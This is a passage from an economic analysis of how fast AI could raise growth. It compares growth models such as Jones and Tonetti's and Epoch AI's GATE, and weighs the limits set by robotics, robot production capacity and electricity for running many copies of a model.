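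A more important simplification is that people whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks. If an AI system does all the accounting, the accountants in the example contribute nothing afterwards. In practice many would find other work, which would increase the supply of exactly the tasks that hold output back. Jones and Tonetti's model also covers this possibility. If people do all the work to begin with, are equally good at every task, and move freely to whatever AI can't do, the gain becomes

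(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

When σ = 0.5, this is the square of the original gain, so 20-fold becomes 400-fold. The table's last column shows the resulting growth rates. They are far too optimistic, because retraining takes time and some of the inputs are machines that can't do other work. But they change one verdict. The world with restrictive law now passes, with growth of 32% a year, because everyone AI displaces moves into the protected occupations. How easily people change jobs is therefore another outside condition, and it interacts with the law.

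The result in the favourable world depends on setting σ to 0.5. That choice is defensible, since Anthropic's economic scenarios also use it. But at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, freeing tasks worth 95% of output raises output only 3.6-fold, or 14% a year over ten years. The model then fails the test in all five worlds if workers stay in their current tasks.

The growth rates are also averages. If AI instead took over an equal slice of tasks each year, growth would start slowly and accelerate as the weak links disappeared. In the world with restrictive law, growth would exceed 20% in the last two of the ten years. In the forty-year world, it would exceed 20% in the last three, although even the final decade would average only 19%. Anyone who defines a milestone by a growth rate therefore needs to specify the period over which to measure it. Ordinary growth from other sources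 matters much less, since adding 2% a year to each world would not change any verdict in the main growth column.

### When automation speeds up research

The example also leaves out feedback. AI that raises output can help pay for research, and research makes machines better. Jones and Tonetti include this loop in a second version of their model:

1. New ideas make machines more productive, and they improve people's productivity much more slowly.
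2. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks, and firms switch.
3. Output rises, and a fixed share of it goes into research.
4. Research produces more ideas, and the cycle repeats.

They fit this model to American history since 1950 and run it forward in two ways. The first assumes that AI continues the pattern of earlier automation across private business, in which machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

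The second assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people has been 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and reaches 20% some time between 2040 and 2060. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Since that is impossible, the result is best read as a sign that growth would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped it.

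The explosion happens only if machines can eventually do every task, or if the share left for people shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti also run a case in which 3% of tasks always need a person. In that case, growth rises for a while, then falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at those tasks. In the simulation based on private business, this case is indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years, so growth statistics might not show for decades which path the economy is on.

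The historical numbers behind the simulations are less certain than the algebra. No agency collects data on the share of tasks firms automated in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. They call this a "heroic measurement" and also test the case where automation was half as fast. Their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow simulation uses 3.6 as an input, so its precise dates deserve little weight.

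Neither simulation includes electricity, regulation or a separate delay for adoption, so firms switch to machines as soon as machines become cheaper. But all three factors affected the historical record, so the slow simulation implicitly assumes that outside conditions will hold back AI about as much as they held back earlier machines. The fast simulation assumes that conditions everywhere will be as favourable as they have been for making computers. Each simulation therefore combines assumptions about AI with assumptions about the world, and the model can't separate them. Slow growth would not necessarily mean low danger. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they slow its benefits.

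### Replies from people who expect faster growth

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts the exercise as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to transform the economy. Coey was responding to an earlier draft with slower results, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion became visible only after 2100, but the objections still apply to the March version.

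In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey instead expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is where the money would be. In the world without robots, inventing good ones would raise output from twice its original level to 20 times, so a large part of the world's talent and capital would presumably go into robotics. This argument is stronger for bottlenecks that engineers can remove than for legal ones, since a laboratory can show that an AI surgeon is safe but can't grant it a licence.

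Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model. Each task could then use AI workers as well as people and ordinary machines, and the number of AI workers would grow as companies invested in them. This would relieve what Coey sees as the main drag on growth, the slow increase in human labour. It could bring the gains much sooner, but it would not change the five-worlds figures, which already assume unlimited free AI labour on every task that AI can do and is allowed to do. More digital workers would help with the remaining tasks only if they could perform them, and without robots they could not do physical work such as mending a roof.

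Coey also suggests that AI might help people at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as substitutes within each task, so a better machine never makes a person better at that task. But many people use AI as an assistant. An electrician, for example, might finish a job sooner with an AI system that can read the wiring diagram and diagnose the fault. In the world without robots, AI doubles output by taking over half the tasks, and the test requires a 6.2-fold rise. People doing the other half would therefore have to become about three times as productive within ten years. That seems a lot to expect from advice alone. Still, any improvement in their work raises total output in proportion, so this may be the most useful of Coey's proposals for physical work.

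Coey's remaining objections are about research. The model has one general stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that mainly speeds up the development of better AI. And the historical relationship between research spending and new ideas may not last if AI helps scientists choose better experiments or combine earlier findings. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

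*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. When it was published in July, the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's simulated scenarios had growth reaching 13% by 2040. A milestone set at 20% growth would therefore be reached by 2040 under the post's forecast but not in that scenario.

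### How two other models handle adoption

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had already built a growth model with digital workers, *GATE* (2025). In the model, spending on chips and research adds to a stock of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in hardware and algorithms. Developers use some of this to train AI and the rest to run it. Larger training runs let AI do a larger fraction of tasks, up to a threshold where it can do all of them. The amount of compute left to run the trained systems determines the number of digital workers. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are complements, so the ones AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others.

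GATE has no separate adoption lag. An imaginary planner, who wants to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible, puts AI to work on a task whenever the benefits exceed the costs, with no delay for persuading sceptical managers or changing hospital procedures. The cost of building does slow the planner down, because adding chips or other equipment faster makes each addition more expensive. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move instantly to other tasks, as in the last column of the table above. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which displaced workers never find another task.

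GATE leaves out most of the other outside conditions. It doesn't include regulations that would keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judging and practising law, though Epoch AI says it may add them later. Users can imitate some kinds of regulation by capping the size of training runs or taxing chips, but those measures restrict the development of AI, not the jobs it may do. GATE also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so large enough training runs eventually automate bricklaying as well as bookkeeping. It limits total computing by the heat the planet can safely absorb, but leaves electricity supply, a much nearer constraint, to future versions.

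GATE therefore describes a world fairly close to the first of the five. It is useful for estimating how quickly AI could change the economy if investment were almost the only constraint. Using its growth rates as a forecast would mean assuming that robotics, electricity supply and regulation will do little to slow that change. Its results may still be too low in one respect, because it leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI.

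*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), which Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues wrote for Anthropic, gives adoption a number of its own. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity is

0.6 × (share of tasks AI affects) × (share of those tasks' instances done with AI) × (saving per instance).

Labour's share of income is 0.6, and an instance is one occasion of doing a task, such as reviewing one contract. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, people use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks, and the saving is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying all four numbers gives a productivity gain of about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3% because firms also invest in more equipment as AI takes over work.

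In the scenarios, AI is used in 10% of instances in mid-2026. Census surveys from late 2025 found 18% of American firms using AI, but the economists chose a lower number because firms that have AI use it for few tasks, and only some of the time. By 2030, use reaches 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the scenario, while the share of tasks that AI affects reaches 20%, 30% or 50%. Growth in 2030 is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, so even the "extreme change" scenario would miss a 20% growth threshold.

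That result also depends on how easily investors can supply more capital, such as data centres. The economists re-ran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about this and left the AI settings unchanged. GDP was 21% higher by 2030 when capital was hard to expand, and 43% higher when investors would supply any amount at the usual return. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. They also have no separate input for regulation, so a law banning some use of AI would have to be modelled as lower adoption.

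Because the formula multiplies its terms, higher adoption can make up for lower ability, and vice versa. If the saving per instance were equal, AI that affected half of all tasks but was used in only a fifth of instances would raise productivity as much as AI that affected a fifth of tasks and was used in half of instances. The survey that accompanies the scenarios gives a less extreme example. In it, 10,980 American adults estimated what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. The median answers imply that AI will affect 44% of tasks, close to the extreme scenario, but that people will use it for only 40% of what it can do. Running each person's answers through the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%, almost the same as in the middle scenario, where AI is considerably less capable.

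## Automating remote work without capable robots

The growth example assumed, for illustration, that in a world without robots AI took over tasks worth half of all output. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) tried to replace such guesses with measurements. He supposed that AI could do all remote work, meaning work a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, while everything else still needed people. He estimated how much work is remote, then how well extra remote work can make up for scarce physical work, and finally how much output would rise.

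For the first part, Barnett used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled each task as remote or not, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks came out as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. Barnett suspects that the results differ because Dingel and Neiman considered what people could manage during a pandemic, when standards were lower.

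### From remote work to growth

Barnett's formula is a two-task version of the one in the growth example:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

R is the number of remote workers, N is the number of other workers, α is 0.34, A is a general productivity factor, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. AI multiplies R by 100 to 1,000, which would require tens of billions of digital workers in data centres. Half of the people they displace move to physical work.

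The second part of the analysis, estimating σ, matters most. If σ is below one, physical work is a weak link and the gains soon run out. If it is well above one, the economy can keep growing by doing more and more of what computers are good at. Barnett drew on three kinds of evidence:

- About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett infers that remote work can replace a lot of work done in person. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gives a σ of about 13, although he warns readers not to trust the exact number.
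- Skilled and unskilled labour are a rough stand-in for remote and physical work. A review of 682 published estimates found that most put the elasticity between them at 1 to 3, and that the true value may be nearer 4 because journals had favoured low estimates.
- Food and other goods are hard to substitute, since a starving person can't eat a refrigerator. Studies often set this elasticity at about 0.5, which Barnett takes as a pessimistic lower bound.

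Output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises more than tenfold if σ is 10. Over a decade, doubling means growth of about 7% a year, while a rise of more than tenfold means over 25%. Barnett thinks the larger rise is more likely. Only that rise would meet Cotra's test of 20% annual growth, which requires output to grow 6.2-fold over ten years.

One criticism of the high estimate of σ is that the pandemic made σ look higher than it is. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones people could most easily move, so they provide little evidence about bricklaying or surgery. Government stimulus also kept output from falling further.

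The second concerns the formula, which keeps σ constant however much R grows. Economists usually apply such formulas to small changes, not to a thousandfold increase. One critic worked through an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs some remote and some physical labour. At first customers can easily switch from bricks to accounts, so σ for the whole economy is about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. As remote labour becomes nearly free, both firms spend a growing share of their budgets on the physical labour they still need, and σ falls below one. In one version output stops rising at about 2.3 times its original level. In another it still rises 50-fold, because almost everyone ends up working in accounting. So today's economic data are compatible with both passing the test and failing it.

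The critic also doubts the lower bound of 0.5, which comes from work on food prices in developing countries and looks more like an informed guess than a measurement. Some studies of how industries use each other's products find elasticities close to zero. The following table applies Barnett's formula to other values of σ, keeping his other assumptions.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output rises by a factor of | Growth a year over ten years | At least 20%? |
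|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.3 | 2% | No |
| 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value | 1.5 | 4% | No |
| 0.5, Barnett's pessimistic case | 1.9 | 7% | No |
| 1 | 5.6 to 12 | 19% to 28% | Depends on the number of digital workers |
| 10, Barnett's optimistic case | 30 to 300 | 41% to 77% | Yes |

The criticism therefore lowers the bottom of the range from about 1.9 to perhaps 1.3 and leaves little support for the top. However, remote tasks pay better than average, so their share of the economy is probably above 34%. Raising α to 46%, Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the share of wages from jobs that can be done remotely, increases the pessimistic result from 1.9 to about 2.3, but that result still fails.

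Barnett concedes that output may have held up in 2020 instead because people can do far more work remotely than they normally choose to. He argues that this hardly matters, because it would also give AI more to do. But it does matter for the growth test, because with σ at 0.5, about two-thirds of all work would have to be remote for output to rise 6.2-fold, and no count of remote work is close to that share.

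### Robots in late 2026

The assumption that robots can't yet do most physical work is close to true in late 2026, though production is growing quickly. Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year differ by a factor of two. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives one firm's estimate of 19,100. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure above 22,000. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

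Counterpoint and IDC disagree partly about small manufacturers. Counterpoint attributes about 16,700 robots to the two largest manufacturers, Agibot and Unitree, while IDC attributes about 13,600 to them. IDC's total is still higher, so it must have counted about 11,400 robots from all other manufacturers, compared with Counterpoint's 5,300. The two may define "humanoid" differently, since some of these companies sell machines with two arms on a wheeled base.

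Firms can also count robots at different stages. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. The 9% gap between robots built and sold is far too small to explain the difference between counts of 25,000 and 40,000. The committee did not disclose its method, so the highest count remains unexplained.

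Most of these robots don't replace workers. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and another 19% to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. IDC uses different categories, but the figures Koetsier reports from it are similar. About 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier, so buyers are gradually shifting towards practical work.

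Most of what is known about the factory robots' performance comes from the companies that make them. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment-factory trials by the company Aitu, whose robots successfully separate pieces of one type of fabric, for one product, 97% of the time. Aitu expects each robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. Another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at an electronics plant. On a seat-belt line, the same model cut an 18-second job to as little as 12.9 seconds.

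These are good results for narrow jobs. But a robot that handled one piece of fabric every 12 seconds with a 97% success rate would fail about nine times an hour, so somebody would have to stay nearby. Aitu's general manager says the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people. Other executives interviewed for *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoids struggle whenever a task departs from the programmed routine. Independent figures for breakdowns, supervision and repair would be a better guide to useful labour than shipment counts, but manufacturers have published few of them.

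The purchase price is no longer the main obstacle. The average humanoid cost just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Aitu's 18-month payback period is about 13 times as long. Lower Chinese wages may explain some of the difference, but a robot that can do only one step of a job also saves less money.

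### Could the AI supply its own robots?

All of this describes robots controlled by today's software. The best reply to Barnett's scenario is that an AI able to do every remote job would change robotics. It could design robots, write their control software, run the simulations that train them and operate them. If so, the supply of robots depends partly on the model m, and it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed feature of the world w.

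In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written at the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, so industry grows without waiting for more human workers. They see only two main barriers to this, control and cost. Control means teaching a robot to move as flexibly as a person. They think this depends on better algorithms and larger AI systems, both of which rapid AI progress would provide.

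Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds that people already do skilled physical work remotely. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms. These machines are good enough for such jobs when a person controls them, so an AI with a person's skill at the controls could use fairly crude hardware. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

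A weakness of the category of remote work is that it depends on the equipment firms use. Driving a crane is physical work if the driver sits in the cab, but remote work if the crane has cameras and a network connection. Barnett's 34% reflects the machines that exist now. As firms install more machines that people can operate remotely, the share of remote work rises, even if AI stays the same.

### Moravec's paradox

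The main reason to doubt that robot control will come easily is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Skills people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup, are often harder to automate than skills they find difficult, such as mathematics. This fits recent history, in which AI systems have proved long-standing open conjectures while most humanoid robots remain in laboratories and exhibitions.

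Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, turns the paradox into a growth model. People or computers can do each task, and computers take over when there is enough computing to replace all the human hours spent on it. In the worked example:

1. People do a billion hours of work a year. Replacing one hour takes 10¹⁴ computer operations if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical.
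2. The world starts with 10²² operations a year, and this supply grows by about 22% annually.
3. Automating all the cognitive work takes 10²³ operations, ten times the starting supply, which arrives after 11.5 years.
4. Automating all the physical work takes 10³⁰, a hundred million times the starting supply, which arrives after about 92 years.

In the intermediate case, people keep doing the physical work and earn about half of all income. Output depends equally on physical and remote work, so it grows roughly half as fast as computing, or about 10% a year. That would be remarkably fast, but only half the rate Cotra's test requires.

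The 80-year gap depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Bara cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second for reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for dexterous robots, so physical work could need between a hundred and ten million times as much computing. The example assumes ten million. If the figure were a hundred, the gap would last 23 years. It would also last about 23 years if the figure stayed at ten million but the supply of computing doubled every year, and less than seven years if both changes applied. Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing can automate, but gives little reason to think such tasks exist, beyond mentioning limits on energy and reaction time.

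Binder responds to the paradox by arguing that remote work already includes the difficult skills. Doing all of it, from mechanical engineering to animation, requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Language models can already direct robot arms and fly drones, and systems trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry.

Whether an AI that can do "all remote work" can also control robots well depends on what the phrase means. If it means the remote tasks that O*NET lists today, which are mostly paperwork, analysis and conversation, an AI might do all of them and still be too slow or clumsy to thread a cable behind a panel by feel. If it means anything a person could do through an internet connection, including steering a robot, then the AI can control robots by definition. Forecasters who disagree about robots may just be reading the phrase differently.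 Those who use the second definition should expect such an AI later, because it would be much harder to build.

### How fast factories could build robots

Even if the control problem is solved, someone still has to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace is a reliable guide to future growth, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing.

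New capacity requires new factories. In China, a company with unlimited money might build one in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, building one takes two years or more, while converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, so robot makers could build only about 500,000 humanoids annually even if they bought them all. IDC's forecast for 2030 is more than 750,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), and already depends on growth in the reducer supply.

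Denain and Rivière also imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They judge that three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot could work about five times as many hours as an employee. If so, even 10 million robots, a full year's output at the high end, would do the work of only 50 million people, which is less than 3% of the billions who do physical work. Robotic arms, self-driving vehicles and other machines would add to this.

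These estimates assume that human engineers and managers run everything and that robots don't help to build robots. The idea of an industrial explosion depends on dropping both assumptions. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time. Their number then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. This is 32% growth a year, well above Cotra's threshold.

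But only the automated part of the economy grows at that rate. If it began as 1% of the economy and expanded only by reinvesting its own output, it would take about 16 years to match the rest, even if the rest did not grow. Outside investment would shorten this considerably, since a robot that replaces a well-paid worker pays for itself within months. AI could also direct human workers to build the first robots and factories.

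Binder reaches faster rates with more detailed data. He used official US tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how quickly the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most output went into building more machines. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. He expects the first doubling of total production to take longer, several years, because today's factories mostly make consumer goods. If it took four years, growth would average 19% a year over that period, just short of the test, and would far exceed it afterward.

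Binder measures physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, and doesn't convert it into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. An economy could therefore double its physical output every year while official GDP grew much less. A milestone defined by GDP might not be reached until some time after an industrial explosion began.

He also argues that a few tasks that can't be automated would not limit growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that robots already do nearly everything. In Barnett's scenario, people must still do 66 tasks in every 100. If workers from the other 34 switched to those tasks, people could do only about 1.5 times as much physical work as before.

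Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. A commentator who reposted it wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because the tables show what an automated economy could produce once suitable machines exist, but not whether AI will learn to control those machines or whether investors and governments will choose to build them at full speed.

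A sufficiently capable AI would probably end the shortage of robots eventually, but how soon would depend on where people used it. In China, where suppliers and robot makers share the same industrial districts, new factories could open within a year. With the same AI, a Western country without spare car plants could need more than two years to get its first new robots, unless it could import them.

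## Electricity for running many copies of a model

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that a company can copy within hours, but each running copy occupies chips and draws power for as long as it works. If a model could do any office job, one copy would do the work of a few people. Doing much of a country's office work would take millions of copies, so whether AI can "readily automate" work, in Davidson's sense, depends on computing capacity.

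### From power station to running copy

Transmission lines carry electricity from a power station towards a data centre, transformers lower its voltage, and the chips inside the data centre use it to run copies of the model. The developer must first apply to the grid operator for a connection. The operator's engineers work out whether the existing lines can carry the extra load and, if not, what needs to be built. Applications wait in a queue, which overstates real demand. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy forecasts, expects that some projects will never be built, and notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres often request a bigger connection than they need at first.

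The table shows typical waits. The waits for turbines, transformers and memory come from *The IEA Weighs in* (2026), a newsletter article about the IEA's latest report. The wait for transmission lines comes from the IEA's 2025 report, as summarised by NS Energy.

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Turbines for a new gas power station | About 5 years |
| A new transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years |
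| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Memory for AI chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Copies of the model, once the chips are running | Less than a day |

Developers can order most of these things at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest:

T = max(T_generation, T_line, T_transformers, T_building, T_chips).

A data center next to a substation with spare capacity might open in two or three years, while one that needs a new power line might take eight, even if both use the same chips and run the same model.

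Higher spending has not shortened these waits much so far. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. Yet it has barely raised its forecast of all data centres' electricity use in 2030, from 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) to 950. They used 485 TWh in 2025. The agency says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the near term.

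Equipment and grid connections are in short supply where developers want to build data centres, but the world as a whole is not short of electricity. Data centres would account for only about 3% of global demand in 2030. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the IEA expects world consumption to rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027, an increase of more than twice what all data centres would use in 2030.

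### How many workers the power could support

The number of worker-equivalents that a country can run is

N = P / p,

where P is the power available for running AI and p is the power needed per worker-equivalent. Here a worker-equivalent means AI that works as many hours as one full-time employee, however good the work is. Nobody publishes p, but a rough value follows from figures that testers and researchers have published:

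1. An agent is one continuously running session of a model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test in which one megawatt of Nvidia's GB300 chips supported 61,400 agents, or about 16 watts each. NVIDIA says the agents ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model.
2. This covers only the power drawn by the chips and their memory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes the test. Cooling, networking and other equipment also use electricity. Doubling the figure to allow for them, which is a rough assumption, gives 33 watts.
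3. The best models need far more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents at once. For frontier models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million. A frontier agent therefore takes 11 to 58 times as much hardware and, if power rises in proportion, between 0.36 and 1.9 kilowatts.
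4. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. Dividing by 4.2 gives a p of about 90 to 450 watts.

For P, Tech Jacks Solutions, in a brief on the IEA's report, puts the electricity use of AI-focused data centres at about 465 TWh in 2030, triple the 2025 level. That implies 155 TWh in 2025, or an average of 17.7 gigawatts (GW). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. If electricity use follows the same split, American AI data centres averaged 12.7 GW in 2025 and will average 38.2 GW in 2030.

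Some of that power goes to training new models and to other uses, so the last column of the table is based on the assumption that only a fifth of it runs agents. Li and Bye assume that the same share of computing earns revenue by running agents.

| Year | Average US power for AI | Worker-equivalents if all of it runs agents | If a fifth of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.7 GW | 28 to 140 million | 6 to 28 million |
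| 2030 | 38.2 GW | 85 to 425 million | 17 to 85 million |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The power available in 2030 could support between a sixth as many agents and more than four times as many. The row for 2025 is a high estimate because it assumes that every chip was a GB300. Older H200 chips support only 2,600 DeepSeek agents per megawatt, about a twenty-fourth as many as GB300s.

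Hours are also a poor measure of labour. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the worldwide total at only 6.8 million digital employees, but estimates that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. In jobs that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software, they would be no faster than people and might be slower, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person would. The kind of work can therefore change the estimate by more than the whole range of p does.

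Poor quality further reduces the number of useful copies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. A growth milestone requires completed work, so running a million agents would not bring it closer if people had to redo their output.

### The same model on two grids

Suppose two countries use the same AI model and have 30 million office workers each. Each country reaches an impact milestone when AI supplies as many working hours as its office workers do. If each worker-equivalent needs 200 watts, the milestone takes 6 GW in each country. The number of workers is invented, but 200 watts is near the middle of the range above.

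The first country has spare power stations and lines, and can connect 10 GW of data centres within two years. That is enough to run 50 million worker-equivalents, so the country meets the milestone. The second can connect only 1 GW in that time, enough for 5 million, and has to build a transmission line before it can connect the other 9 GW. If the line takes eight years, the second country meets the milestone six years after the first, although the model's test results would be the same in both.

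Britain resembles the second country in some ways. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports that the 140 data centres proposed there could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Many of them will presumably never be built, but even a fifth would add a heavy load to the grid.

A country with a good grid still needs chips to run many copies of a model. China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Doubling the electricity supply to a site like Horinger would not let it run more copies without more chips.

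### Power as a cost

There is a good case that developers will get around the electricity shortage by paying more for power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a frontier agent drawing 0.36 to 1.9 kilowatts uses between 4 and 19 cents of electricity an hour. If the price rose tenfold, it would still use less than $2 of electricity an hour, far below most American wages. The price of electricity would therefore seldom decide whether an AI system was cheaper than a person, and a company that wanted power quickly could afford to pay a great deal for it. Li and Bye's estimate fits this view, since it starts from the supply of memory chips and mentions data-centre construction only as a possible cause of delay.

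Many American developers are planning their own gas-fired power stations because grid connections are slow. Kauf's (2026) presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows 47 GW of such projects in development or proposed. *The IEA Weighs in* reports 70 GW proposed but only 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

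These projects also face the equipment shortage, because they need turbines, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because generators break down and the load from AI servers can swing by more than half within a second. If its forecast of 15 to 27 GW refers to generating capacity, that capacity could reliably supply only about 9 to 21 GW of demand. The agency is therefore unsure that private gas power is any quicker than the grid for data centres at scale.

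Other options may help later or in part. Developers' agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors rose from 25 to 45 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but such agreements are signed long before a reactor is working. With a flexible connection, a data centre gets power sooner in return for using less when the grid is under strain. This suits AI better than many industries because operators can postpone some work, such as parts of a training run, for a few hours.

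### Falling cost and energy per task

A fall in p could increase the number of copies a country can run by more than new power stations would. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the energy needed fell as quickly, then in less than a year the second country in the example could run its 30 million worker-equivalents on its original 1 GW, without the new line.

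But the price of using a model can fall without its energy use falling, because the price covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity. Li and Bye's revenue estimates imply that a frontier agent costs between $9 and $90 an hour at current prices, so electricity accounts for at most about 2% of the price. A developer that halved its profit margin would make the same work cheaper without saving any energy. If the price fell because of a smaller model or a faster chip, energy use would normally fall too.

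The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. Even so, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, as people used AI more and for harder tasks. A task that involves an agent, video or long reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

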